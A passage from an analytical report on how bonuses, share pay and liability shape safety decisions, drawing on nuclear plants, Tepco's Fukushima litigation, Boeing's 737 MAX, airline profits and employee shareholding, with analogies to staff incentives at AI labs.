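A bonus based on an inspection has one clear advantage over shares, which is that the manager can lose money for neglecting a valve years before it causes an accident, or even if it never does. But managers paid for a good rating have a reason to prepare for the visit and to tell the inspectors less. An inspector who works at another plant, and may soon be inspected in turn, could also be reluctant to give a rating that costs a manager their bonus.

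### When regulators reward output

State commissions set electricity prices for many utilities, and some created a different financial incentive. They let a utility earn more if its reactor met a performance standard and less if it did not. This was meant to protect customers, who otherwise paid for replacement electricity whenever a badly run reactor was idle.

One question for NRC staff after the Three Mile Island accident was whether checking a utility's finances could reveal when it might be tempted to cut corners (NRC, *Task IV.F*). In 1990 the NRC addressed the state schemes in a draft policy statement, *Possible Safety Impacts of Economic Performance Incentives*. The NRC's chairman, Kenneth Carr, thought the statement was unnecessary for the time being but let it go out for public comment (NRC, 1990).

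The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepted that rewards for production might not threaten safety immediately, but it worried that incentive schemes could indirectly influence a utility's decisions on matters that NRC licences did not cover. It thought that such schemes should give safety as much weight as production.

The danger depends heavily on how a scheme is designed. Suppose a utility earns an extra $10 million only if its reactor runs for at least 75% of the year. With ten days left in December, the reactor has run for 268 days and needs six more. An engineer then notices something odd and wants to shut it down for ten days to investigate. The shutdown would cost the company the whole $10 million, on top of the lost electricity sales. If the scheme instead paid a small amount for each extra day, averaged over three years, the same shutdown would cost far less, because ten days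 is less than 1% of three years.

Pay in shares usually works more like the second scheme, since a small delay costs a holder a small amount. But most of Anthropic's restricted units paid staff nothing until the company listed, so in the final weeks before the listing, anyone who raised a problem serious enough to stop it would have been in the same position as the engineer in December.

The NRC could not change the state schemes itself, because it regulates safety, not prices. In May 1991 its staff recommended a final policy statement and a letter to the state commissions and the federal energy regulator (NRC, 1991). It is harder to establish whether any state's scheme made a reactor more dangerous, and the NRC's argument rested mainly on what the incentives might do.

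### The hole in the lid at Davis-Besse

On 5 March 2002, maintenance workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*. The vessel holds the hot, pressurised water around the nuclear fuel and is one of three barriers that keep radioactive material from escaping. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes in the lid and corroded the steel. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, called it the industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island.

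Tubes like these had already cracked at other plants of the same kind, so in 2001 the NRC drafted an order requiring Davis-Besse to shut down for an inspection by 31 December. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, resisted, saying the plant could run safely until it refuelled at the end of March. The NRC shelved the order and let the plant run until 16 February, as NIRS, a group opposed to nuclear power, recounts.

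Those 47 extra days were worth at most about $40 million in electricity, if the plant produced 900 megawatts and sold it at $40 a megawatt-hour. The lid did not fail during the postponement, but FirstEnergy still had to make the repair. Davis-Besse stayed shut for about two years, which at the same price would mean more than $600 million of lost sales.

An inspection in December would have found the same hole, so most of that loss came from several years of neglect rather than the last six weeks. The plant's managers had let a hidden loss grow, rather like the New England bankers who kept renewing bad loans.

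FirstEnergy's own investigators blamed a weak concern for nuclear safety. According to the company's slides on their findings, the plant combined "a focus on production, established by management" with doing the minimum to satisfy regulators. FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary, FENOC, later told the NRC that the root cause was its failure to carry out the plant's programme for controlling boric acid corrosion. Done properly, the programme would have caught the leaks before the plant refuelled in 2000. The two explanations are compatible, since managers who care mostly about output are likely to neglect a maintenance programme that never seems urgent.

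It is unclear how far bonuses produced this focus on output. A manager can care too much about production without any bonus for it, because lost output is easier to see than a slightly thinner lid, and because promotion and the respect of head office can also depend on output. The case is therefore good evidence that commercial pressure can make a company neglect a serious danger for years, but weaker evidence about the effect of pay.

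FirstEnergy promised to keep the plant closed until it had replaced the lid and changed the plant's safety culture. It is less clear whether it also changed managers' bonuses. In 2005 the NRC proposed $5.45 million in penalties (NRC, *EA-05-071*, 2005). A further $28 million fine and three indictments followed over false reports about the plant's condition (EHS Today, *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC*). The penalties totaled about $33 million, less than the assumed value of the electricity from the 47 days. The threat of personal prosecution probably frightened managers more than the fines, which the company's shareholders would bear.

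INPO inspected American plants during the years the corrosion grew, and FirstEnergy had a large investment to protect, but neither was enough to stop it. The NRC's inspectors also missed the corrosion.

### Profit-seeking owners and safer reactors

Davis-Besse suggests that owners who care more about production will run more dangerous plants. Electricity reforms around the same time made it possible to test this. Public utilities with state-regulated prices sold about half of America's commercial reactors to independent power producers that charged market prices.

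Some policymakers feared that the new owners of nuclear plants would ignore safety to make more money. Others expected them to avoid problems that would force a costly shutdown (Hausman, 2011). *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014), the published version of the study, found that safety improved after the sales.

She compared the change at plants that were sold with the change at plants that stayed with their utilities, because the whole industry was improving. If unsafe events fell from 1 a year to 0.6 at sold plants and from 1 to 0.8 at the others (invented figures), she would attribute a fall of 0.2 to the sales. Her measures included fires, escalated enforcement (the NRC's more serious penalties) and "initiating events", which are unplanned emergency shutdowns. In her summary for LSE (2014), she describes the estimates as noisy because unsafe events are rare, but says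 they held up under several versions of the analysis.

The sold plants also produced substantially more electricity, according to research by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram that Hausman's summary mentions. Idling a reactor saves little money, because fuel is cheap and staff, security and financing cost almost as much as when it is running. A regulated utility could often recover the cost of an outage from its customers, whereas an independent owner earned nothing until the reactor restarted. The new owners therefore had a strong reason to maintain equipment that might otherwise break down and stop the plant, so higher output did not have to come at the expense of safety.

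Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the part of this research that uses initiating events. After correcting what they saw as problems with the data and methods, they found a much smaller and less certain effect. Without 2008 and 2009, they could not distinguish it from chance. An improvement that depends on two years is weak evidence that profit made reactors safer. But their results do not suggest that safety got worse, which was the original fear.

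Experience, rather than the owners' new incentives, may explain part of any improvement after the sales, because some buyers bought many reactors and could spread good practice between them.

The biggest limit on the result is that it counts emergency shutdowns, not disasters. An emergency shutdown costs the owner money straight away, so a profit-seeking owner should want fewer of them. But the owner has little more to lose if a meltdown does $100 billion of damage instead of $20 billion. A plant could have fewer shutdowns and be no better protected against a disaster. It might even be worse protected, if its managers became less willing to stop the reactor when they were unsure whether something was wrong.

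At an AI lab, the closest equivalents to emergency shutdowns are outages and embarrassing failures that annoy paying customers. Hausman's result gives some reason to expect staff who own shares to work hard at preventing these. It is much weaker evidence about how they would handle a dangerous model that works well and sells well.

### Tepco's executives and the 13 trillion yen

In July 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former heads of Tepco to pay 13.32 trillion yen, about $97 billion, for failing to prevent the Fukushima accident. Forty-eight shareholders had brought the case, according to Fortune (2022). They sued on Tepco's behalf, in what is called a derivative suit, so the money would have gone to the company and not directly to the people who had lost their homes.

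The case centred on a 2002 warning from a government research body, which estimated a 20% chance within 30 years of a magnitude 8 earthquake, with a tsunami, somewhere along a long stretch of Japan's Pacific coast that included Fukushima. A Tepco subsidiary later used this estimate to calculate that a tsunami at the plant could reach 15.7 metres. The executives noted that experts disagreed and asked an academic society to study the question. Tepco built no new defences in the meantime. This account comes from *東電株主代表訴訟・控訴審の株主敗訴* (2025), a protest by the party Greens Japan (緑の党グリーンズジャパン) against the later ruling.

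The Tokyo High Court cancelled the award on 6 June 2025. It found that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025). The judges did not regard the 2002 estimate as "pressing data" that required immediate action, MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025) reports. They accepted that a nuclear accident could bring down a country and that the former executives bore a heavy social responsibility, but did not find them legally liable.

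By then the shareholders were asking for 23.4 trillion yen, according to the Tokyo High Court's judgment, which rejected that claim too. They said they would appeal to the Supreme Court, which does not appear to have ruled by late November 2026. One of the four, the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, had died in October 2024. The only criminal trial over the accident had also ended without a conviction. In March 2025 the Supreme Court made the acquittals of two other executives final, according to TerraDaily.

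Nobody could have paid the 2022 award. An executive with savings of 1 billion yen would have lost everything to a judgment for that amount, so the other 13 trillion yen added nothing to the financial deterrent. The larger sum may have added to the disgrace, and directors at other companies probably noticed the headlines about $97 billion.

The threat of taking everything a director owns can still be a strong deterrent if it is likely to be carried out. But as with clawbacks at banks, the threat loses most of its effect when directors doubt that a court will enforce it. Asking for 23 trillion yen instead of 13 trillion does not make enforcement more likely.

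Delay weakens the threat further. The shareholders sued in March 2012, a year after the accident, and the first judgment came ten years later. A sea wall would have cost Tepco money immediately, while the disaster it guarded against was unlikely to happen during a director's five years in the job. A 20% chance in 30 years comes to less than 4% in five, and the estimate covered the whole stretch of coast, so the chance for this one plant was lower still.

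The reversal also shows that directors' liability depends heavily on what a court thinks they should have known. The negligence rule that Shavell analysed works only if courts can determine what proper care was, but here two courts considered the same tsunami estimate and reached opposite conclusions. If directors are liable only for dangers they could foresee, they have a reason not to investigate too thoroughly. A Tepco manager who had never asked for the calculation would have had a simpler defence than one who asked and was told that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres. Executives at an AI lab would have the same reason not to commission a test that might show their model is dangerous, unless the law required the test or treated the failure to run it as negligence.

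## Aviation: executive pay at Boeing, airline finances and pilots' own lives

In 2012 a Boeing test pilot used a flight simulator to try out new software for the 737 MAX, an airliner then in development. When the software pushed the nose down at the wrong moment, the pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond to such a fault within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the regulator, the airlines or their pilots about the result, and no rule required it to, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

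The software, known as MCAS, could act on a reading from a single sensor. Faulty readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

### Pay and the schedule

Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, received a bonus and share awards worth about $20 million for 2018, according to Focus Malaysia's *Boeing’s ousted CEO departs with US$62 mil, even without severance pay* (2020). Boeing's *Proxy Statement* for 2026 indicates that the score used to set annual bonuses across the company included no measure of safety or quality until 2021. Annual bonuses therefore gave executives no direct reward for making the MAX safer while it was in development.

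Boeing's managers had strong reasons to finish the 737 MAX quickly. Airbus, Boeing's main rival, was already selling a more efficient competitor. At peak production, Boeing built 52 MAXs a month and made an estimated $12 million to $15 million on each, so every day without production would have delayed at least $20 million of profit. Managers put countdown clocks in the conference room where they reviewed the programme. The head of the programme told investigators that "the value of a day" was one of its mantras.

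Boeing cut 2,000 hours of testing on the aircraft's electronics to save money. It also rejected a backup system for estimating airspeed, partly because of the cost and partly because regulators might then have required pilots to train in a simulator. The backup might have given the Lion Air crew another clue that a sensor had failed.

The clearest link between shares and meeting deadlines involves Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer. After the plane first flew in January 2016, Boeing gave him restricted stock options to thank him for keeping to the schedule. Two months later, he and the head of the programme approved a change that gave MCAS more power to push the nose down at low speed. Within hours, officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, agreed to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. These officials did not know that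 MCAS had been made more powerful.

There is no evidence that the options influenced Teal's decision, and he might have approved the change if he had been paid only a salary. The committee's evidence of schedule pressure is much stronger, because it comes largely from Boeing's own documents and managers. Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the rules.

A well-informed shareholder could rationally have opposed a delay to fix MCAS, even at a level of risk that no passenger would accept. The crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* (2021). Suppose that the fix would have stopped production for three months at the peak rate, and that Boeing would have lost all the profit from those months, up to $2.3 billion. The delay would then have paid for itself only if it lowered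 the chance of the disaster by about 12 percentage points or more. In practice, Boeing would have recovered much of the profit later, so a smaller reduction would have been enough.

### Engineers who worked for Boeing and the FAA

The FAA lets some of a manufacturer's employees check on the FAA's behalf that a design meets the rules. Boeing employed the "authorized representatives" who checked its designs, so they were in much the same position as the risk evaluators Adam Scholl worries about. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

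In 2015, one representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing delivered the aircraft with that weakness. At least four representatives knew about the 10-second simulator test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Ryan Greenblatt asked whether warnings at the labs fail because evaluators stay silent or because the company does not listen, and both happened at Boeing.

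It is unclear whether shares contributed to this, since a representative with no shares could still have worried about missing a promotion. Boeing grants stock units to "certain executives and employees" outside its main long-term plan, according to its *Share-Based Compensation and Other Compensation Arrangements*, and people can also hold Boeing stock through its retirement savings plan. But nobody seems to have published how much stock the MAX's engineers and factory workers owned, or compared the conduct of those who owned a lot and those who owned little.

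In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the factory that built the MAX, wrote to the general manager that exhausted workers and production pressure were endangering quality, and that he hesitated to put his own family on a Boeing aircraft. He later testified that when he told the manager the military would have halted production, the manager replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Boeing kept increasing production, and Pierson retired early.

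### What the chief executive lost

Muilenburg lost his job in December 2019. He received no severance and no bonus for that year, and he forfeited his unvested share awards. The table uses figures from Fox Business' *Boeing's fmr. CEO Muilenburg denied millions in severance but keeping millions*, and the last column is calculated from them.

| | Amount | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Forfeited awards | $14.6 million | 19% |
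| Kept: pension and deferred pay | $28.5 million | 37% |
| Kept: vested long-term awards | $29.4 million | 38% |
| Kept: other stock awards | $4.3 million | 6% |

Fortune (2020) gives higher figures, calculated by Bloomberg. The awards he forfeited could have been worth up to $31 million if Boeing had beaten certain targets, and he kept up to $80.7 million, including vested stock options. He kept more than 70% of the money on either set of figures. The shares he kept had also lost value since the second crash, so his total loss was larger than the forfeited awards.

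Muilenburg's pension and deferred pay were the part of his package most like inside debt, and he kept the whole $28.5 million because Boeing did not fail. Inside debt gives an executive little reason to prevent a disaster that kills hundreds of people but leaves the company solvent. To create that incentive, the company needs a rule that cancels the pay after a serious accident, whether or not the company goes bankrupt.

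### Who paid for the directors' mistakes

Two public pension funds, from New York and Colorado, sued Boeing's directors for failing to oversee the MAX's safety. As in the Tepco case, any money recovered would go to the company. In September 2021 a Delaware judge, Morgan Zurn, let the case proceed, saying the directors had missed a "red flag". Two months later the two sides settled for $237.5 million.

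The directors' insurers paid the whole settlement, and neither the directors nor Boeing had to admit wrongdoing, according to HeraldNet. The plaintiffs' law firm, Lieff Cabraser, calls it the largest cash settlement of its kind in Delaware. Before lawyers' fees were deducted, it came to a little over 1% of what the crashes had cost Boeing.

Delaware law generally prevents a company from paying a settlement like this for its directors, because the company would be paying itself. But the company can insure its directors against such settlements, at its shareholders' expense.

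Insurance like this would cancel the effect of double liability in the launch model, raising the limit from 20% back to 33%. For much the same reason, British bankers have to promise not to insure their deferred bonuses.

An insurer could still make directors more careful by charging reckless boards more or refusing to cover them. But the company pays the premium, so a higher price doesn't reduce the directors' own savings. There is also a good argument for the insurance, because without it, people who could lose a house over an honest mistake might refuse to become directors, and those most willing to take the job might be people with little to lose.

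The settlement may have done more through its other terms. Boeing agreed to appoint a new director and to create an ombudsperson to handle complaints from the employees who act for the FAA, according to The Columbian. An engineer worried about a single sensor could then report it to someone other than a manager with a schedule to meet.

### Safety in the bonus formula

Boeing added safety and quality to its annual bonus score in 2021. Since 2025, one score has determined the bonuses of its top executives and more than 100,000 other employees. Financial results (free cash flow, earnings per share and revenue) make up 80% of it. The other 20% covers safety and "execution" (progress on Boeing's business plans).

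The safety measures, which Boeing developed with the FAA, include hours spent redoing work on each aircraft, shortages of parts, and jobs still unfinished when an aircraft leaves the factory. Like an inspection rating at a nuclear plant, they can reveal sloppy work long before a crash. But a committee of directors chooses the score by looking at all the measures together, without fixed weights, so an employee can't tell how much money any one of them is worth.

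The amounts are small for top executives. Kelly Ortberg, the chief executive, had a target bonus of $3 million for 2025, so the safety and execution part was worth $600,000, or less than 3% of his target pay of $22 million. If his $17.5 million long-term award had all been in ordinary shares, a 10% fall in the share price would have cost him $1.75 million, nearly three times as much as scoring zero on safety and execution.

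Boeing points out that good quality also improves its financial results, and recent events support this. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died, but production slowed. Partly as a result, Boeing missed its cash flow target for 2023 to 2025, and the performance shares tied to it paid nothing. Those shares had made up 55% of the long-term awards its executives received in 2023. This is how share pay should work when a company survives an accident and bears much of the cost, although the penalty came from lost cash, whether or not anyone had been careless.

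For 2025, Boeing replaced the performance shares with options whose exercise price was 20% above the share price. In the launch model, options like these give their holder nothing to lose from a gamble. They were an odd choice for a company trying to regain trust in its safety, though Boeing said its business was too uncertain to set three-year targets. It dropped the options in early 2026. Executives must hold some of the shares that replaced them for two years after they vest, which keeps them exposed to the share price for five years in all.

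There is no good evidence that the new bonus score has made Boeing's aircraft safer. The panel blew out three years after safety entered the formula. Since then, Boeing has increased production, and the FAA has again let it issue some of its own airworthiness certificates. The 2025 score paid out at 131% of target. But Boeing also changed its chief executive and came under much closer inspection, either of which could explain an improvement, and no comparison shows what staff would have done without the bonus score.

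Boeing can also take back executives' pay for misconduct or some kinds of negligence that compromise safety. But executives can make up such losses by changing jobs, as bankers could before Britain tightened its rules. When Jesus Malave became Boeing's finance chief in 2025, the company gave him $7 million in cash to offset shares that his previous employer had clawed back, though that clawback may have had nothing to do with misconduct.

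### Airlines close to their profit targets

Airlines are a better test of financial pressure than Boeing, because there are many of them and they report both profits and accidents. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) examined data on 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines had more accidents and other incidents, and the link was strongest among the smaller airlines. This fits Evans and Gilpatric's model, in which owners worried about weak profits take less care.

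Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University later found a different pattern among 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. He estimated each airline's profit goal from its recent performance, then compared its actual profits with that goal. Airlines had the most accidents when their profits were close to the goal. According to BYU News, an accident became 7% less likely for every 10% that profits were above or below it.

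If an airline exactly on target had a 1% chance of an accident in a given year (an invented figure), one 30% above or below its target would have a chance of about 0.8%. The difference is modest for one airline but adds up over a whole industry.

The likely reason is that a small saving matters most to managers who are just below or just above a target, because postponing some maintenance might determine whether they meet it. Managers far above the target have money to spare, and those far below it can't save enough on maintenance to reach it. The utility that needed six more days of output to earn its $10 million was also just short of a target. Madsen doubts that managers consciously decide to cut safety to meet a target, so the target may affect their judgment of what is safe more than their willingness to take a known risk.

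Both studies find that airlines doing very well are safer than those just getting by. They seem to disagree about airlines in serious trouble, which should be the most dangerous on Rose's evidence and fairly safe on Madsen's. Part of the difference is that Rose measured profitability itself, while Madsen measured it against each airline's own goals. A poor airline can be well ahead of a modest goal, and a rich one can be struggling to match last year's profit. A general tendency for richer airlines to be safer could also hide better safety among the very worst performers. In addition, most of Rose's data come from before 1978, when the government still controlled fares and routes.

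An accident can also lower profits, which might explain part of the link that Rose found. This is less likely to explain Madsen's result, because the cost of an accident would tend to push an airline away from its target, and he found fewer accidents among airlines that were further from their targets.

Neither study looked at pay, but Madsen's result adds to the case against pay that depends on reaching a specific number. An AI lab that has just gone public and is about to narrowly miss its first revenue forecast would be in the position associated with the most accidents among airlines.

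### Pilots who press on

Pilots have more at stake than shareholders. They usually die if their passengers die, and they can't reduce their exposure the way employees can by selling shares in a tender offer. Hardly anyone would knowingly accept a 1% chance of death to arrive on time, so pilots who fly on into dangerous weather have most likely underestimated the danger.

In January 2020 a charter helicopter carrying the basketball player Kobe Bryant flew into cloud near Los Angeles and crashed, killing all nine people on board. The pilot was experienced, and his flight rules required him to stay clear of cloud. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, blamed his decision to continue. It thought he had probably put pressure on himself to complete the trip, and found no evidence that his employer or client had pressed him to.

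The Board also pointed to "plan continuation bias", the tendency to stick to a plan after conditions have changed. Weather often gets worse gradually, so there may be no obvious moment to turn back. The downside of turning back is certain and immediate, while the danger of continuing is hard to judge. Pilots near their destination may also feel they have come too far to give up.

Experience can make this worse. If continuing to fly in bad weather kills a pilot one time in a thousand (an invented figure), a pilot who does it 50 times has a 95% chance of surviving. Nearly all pilots who take this risk that often will therefore survive, and may conclude from their record that they are good at judging the weather.

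Fear for their own lives has probably led pilots to avoid many crashes, but we can't tell how many, since a flight that turns back safely doesn't lead to an investigation. The crashes that still happen show that people can misjudge danger even when their own lives are at stake. Richard Fuld also misjudged the danger at Lehman, despite holding $900 million in its shares. The argument that the leaders of AI labs would never build something that could kill them is therefore reassuring only if they can recognise the danger in time.

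The pilots of the two 737 MAXs had every reason to be careful, but Boeing had taken MCAS out of their manual. On the day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault with a different crew. A third pilot riding in the cockpit worked out what was wrong, and the crew used switches to cut the power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving. After landing, the captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches that had saved them. The next crew had to work out the problem for themselves and did not do so in time.

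### Reporting without punishment

The American aviation industry had learned the value of such information in December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar instruction and narrowly missed the same ridge. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

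The FAA began inviting pilots to report their mistakes in 1975. Many were reluctant, because the FAA could also suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System now receives roughly 100,000 a year from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

A pilot who has strayed from the assigned altitude, for instance, can send NASA an account of what happened. NASA's analysts may call to ask for details. They then remove the pilot's name, return a dated receipt and add the anonymous account to a public database. If the account reveals an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA and others who can fix it. The FAA is not allowed to use the report itself to punish the pilot. If it learns of the mistake another way, it can still record a violation, but it normally won't fine or suspend a pilot who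 reported within 10 days.

Suppose that a suspension would cost a pilot $20,000 and that, without immunity, reporting their own mistake would raise the chance of suspension by five percentage points (both figures are invented). Reporting would then cost the pilot $1,000 on average, while nearly all the benefit would go to strangers on other flights. An AI lab employee considering whether to raise an alarm has the same problem on a larger scale. With immunity, reporting protects the pilot if the FAA finds out anyway, which gives the pilot a selfish reason to report.

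The immunity does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or a pilot's lack of competence, and it is not available to someone whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. It also restrains only the FAA, so an airline can still discipline its own staff. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports is a poor measure of danger. A rise can mean that flying has become more dangerous or that people are reporting more of what happens. *Deregulation and Air Travel Safety* says that figures on near misses between aircraft are highly sensitive to the reporting system, as FAA officials have acknowledged.

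Giving up penalties can also make people less careful, because they no longer fear a fine or suspension. This is probably less of a problem in aviation than in banking, since a careless pilot may die. A banker who approves a bad loan, or an engineer who skips a test on an AI model, usually faces no such danger at work. An AI lab that copied the system would therefore have good reason to keep the exception for deliberate violations and offer immunity mainly for honest mistakes that staff report quickly.

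Immunity also does little good if nobody acts on the reports. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, quoted by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 34% of respondents gave fear of retribution as one reason colleagues did not report safety problems, and 49% believed the agency would not deal with the problems people did report.

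## Staff shareholding, false accounts and injuries in ordinary companies

An accounts clerk who reports that an employer is inflating its profits risks more money than a pilot who reports a mistake to NASA. The clerk may lose their job, and may also lose money on any stock options, because the share price usually falls when the truth comes out. Researchers have studied whether these risks keep ordinary employees quiet, and whether owning shares changes how dangerous their workplaces are. Most staff at an AI lab are in a similar position, since they can see problems but cannot decide what the company does about them.

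### Options and silence about false accounts

*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examines the options that companies grant to staff below the senior executives, using a sample of 663 companies whose shareholders had sued them over false financial reports between 1996 and 2011. It compares these with companies in the same pay database that had faced no such accusation, according to AthensCEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few Whistle-blowers* (2016). The table gives the averages that Posner (2016) reports.

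| Companies and period | Options granted to ordinary staff, as a share of all the company's stock |
|---|---|
| Accused companies, before the misreporting | 2.17% |
| Accused companies, during the misreporting | 2.49% |
| Accused companies, after it became public | 1.67% |
| Companies not accused | 1.62% |

The accused companies granted about 15% more options during the misreporting than before it. They had already been granting more than other companies, so most of the gap between the two groups probably had some other cause.

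At some of the accused companies, an employee went to regulators or the media. Those companies had granted staff options over 1.37% of their stock during the misreporting, compared with 2.44% at companies with no known whistleblower. Including earlier grants, staff held options over 3.47% and 6.14% of the stock, respectively. Call and colleagues conclude that companies discourage whistleblowing by giving staff a financial reason to stay quiet.

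To see how much money this might involve, suppose a company is worth $2 billion and has 2,000 ordinary employees, whose options let them buy shares at 20% below today's price. If the options cover 6.14% of the stock, the average employee would make about $12,000 by exercising them. If they cover 3.47%, the gain would be about $7,000. A 20% fall in the share price would wipe out either gain.

A difference of $5,000 seems too small to decide whether someone accuses their employer of fraud, especially when they could also lose their job. The effect may have come mostly from a few employees with much larger holdings, or the options may not have been the real reason employees stayed silent. If such small amounts do keep people quiet, the effect could be far stronger at OpenAI, where share pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025.

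Call and colleagues accept that their evidence is circumstantial, because they could not observe why anyone did or did not report. *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Sloan, 2016) makes the same criticism and calls the results puzzling in several respects. Sloan offers two other explanations. A company short of cash may both pay staff in options and exaggerate its profits. Or a company may inflate its share price with false accounts, then pay staff in options because the inflated price makes them a cheap form of pay.

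Company size could matter too. Small technology companies tend to give staff a larger part of the stock, and they have fewer employees who might report a fraud. The simple averages cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of the options.

Most of the cases also predate the main American reward for whistleblowers. Since August 2011, people who report breaches of securities law to the Securities and Exchange Commission have been able to receive 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. A large reward could outweigh an employee's losses on options. But a dangerous AI model does not in itself break securities law, so an engineer who reported one might get no reward to offset those losses.

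There is also a good argument that shares should make employees more willing to report. Long-term shareholders are better off if somebody stops a fraud before it grows, as *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* explains. *Do non-executive employees matter in curbing corporate financial fraud?* (Wu, Cao and Zhang, 2023) used differences in when companies introduced employee share plans to study their effect. It found that the plans reduced financial fraud, which fits this argument.

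Whether employees can sell their shares freely may explain part of the disagreement. An employee who can sell next month gains if the fraud stays hidden until then, while one who must hold the shares for years will probably still own them when the fraud is discovered. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* cites research by Rose, Brink and Norman (2018) suggesting that unrestricted stock, which can be sold at any time, reduces whistleblowing.

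### Flattering the accounts without lying

Most companies never commit fraud, but staff can still make profits look better than they are. Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and file equity compensation and earnings management*, looked for this in 9,508 company-years of data from 2004 to 2016. When ordinary staff had more share options, companies did more to inflate their profits by changing how they ran the business, for example by giving customers overly generous credit or making more goods than they could sell.

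Making too many goods raises reported profit because accountants spread a factory's fixed costs over all the goods it makes, but deduct only the share assigned to those it sells. Suppose a factory has fixed costs of $10 million and sells 100,000 machines a year. If it makes exactly that many, each machine is assigned $100 of the fixed costs, and the full $10 million is deducted. If it makes 125,000, each is assigned $80, so only $8 million is deducted. Reported profit rises by $2 million, although the company has sold no more machines and has 25,000 left over.

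The link was stronger at companies with fewer employees, where each person has more influence on the share price and colleagues can watch one another more easily. It was weaker at companies with more independent directors. Holderness and colleagues also tested both of Sloan's explanations, and neither accounted for their results. This makes the earlier finding about options and whistleblowing somewhat more believable.

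They could not tell whether ordinary staff started these practices or carried out instructions from executives. Either way, staff who held more options did not prevent them. If shareholding employees act as well-informed inspectors, we would expect them to object to waste like the 25,000 unsold machines, at least when they expect to own their shares long enough to suffer from it.

### Do staff shareholders want a steadier company?

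Bova, Kolev and colleagues (2015), in *Non-Executive Employee Ownership and Corporate Risk*, found that companies were less risky when employees below executive level owned more of the company's stock. They could not completely rule out another explanation for the link, but a series of tests suggested that this was a minor problem.

The link was stronger where executives received more of their pay in options. One possible reason is that options can make executives bolder, as in the launch model, so cautious employees have more risk-taking to resist. If so, ordinary staff can restrain executives, at least to some extent.

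Lepetit, Tran and Tran (2023) found a similar pattern at European banks between 2005 and 2019. Share ownership by executives and by other staff were each associated with lower risk, though this depended on employees' ability and incentives to take risks.

Research like this usually measures a company's risk by how much its share price moves. For example, *Employee Inside Debt and Firm Risk-Taking* (Dasgupta, Lin and colleagues, 2014) measured the total movement and divided it into the part that followed the stock market and the part specific to the company.

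These measures miss most of the harm that a disaster could do to outsiders. Suppose an AI lab's yearly share returns have a standard deviation of 40%, and each year it has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that makes the shares worthless and does $10 trillion of damage to other people. The expected damage to outsiders is $10 billion a year, but the risk raises the standard deviation only to about 40.1%. In a year without a disaster, the share price might not reflect the danger at all.

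Employees who want a steady share price might even oppose some safety measures. A lab's sudden announcement that it was delaying its next model could move the price more than the small chance of disaster the delay was meant to reduce.

Dasgupta and colleagues studied the savings that staff at many Japanese companies deposited with their employer, a form of inside debt held by ordinary employees. Among 2,104 companies, those with more of these deposits had lower risk by all three measures and made fewer risky investments, although they borrowed more.

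In 2003, a law changed where employees' deposits ranked among a bankrupt company's debts, and many employees withdrew their money. This gave the researchers a natural experiment, though an imperfect one, because employees who thought their company was in danger had the strongest reason to withdraw. The study is still some evidence that debt-like pay can reduce risk-taking when ordinary employees hold it.

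### Injuries at companies that employees own

Workplace accidents are a more direct measure of safety than share prices. Some plywood mills in the American Pacific Northwest were cooperatives owned by people who worked in them. An owner who ignored a dangerous saw risked injury as well as financial loss.

Grunberg (1986), in *Safety, Productivity and the Social Relations in Production*, compared ten of these cooperatives with four conventional firms. The cooperatives had worse accident records, which Grunberg attributed to their tendency to report too many accidents and the conventional firms' tendency to report too few. Call and colleagues found that staff kept quiet more often where they held more options, but the plywood workers who owned their mills seem to have been more open about accidents. These workers also had a say in running the mill, which option holders at a large company usually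 lack.

In *The Relationship of Employee Ownership and Participation to Workplace Safety* (1996), Grunberg, Moore and Greenberg asked 1,285 workers in the wood products industry about their experiences instead of using official accident records. The workers came from cooperatives, companies with employee stock ownership plans (ESOPs), and conventional firms with and without a union. The study called the results "disappointing for advocates of employee ownership".

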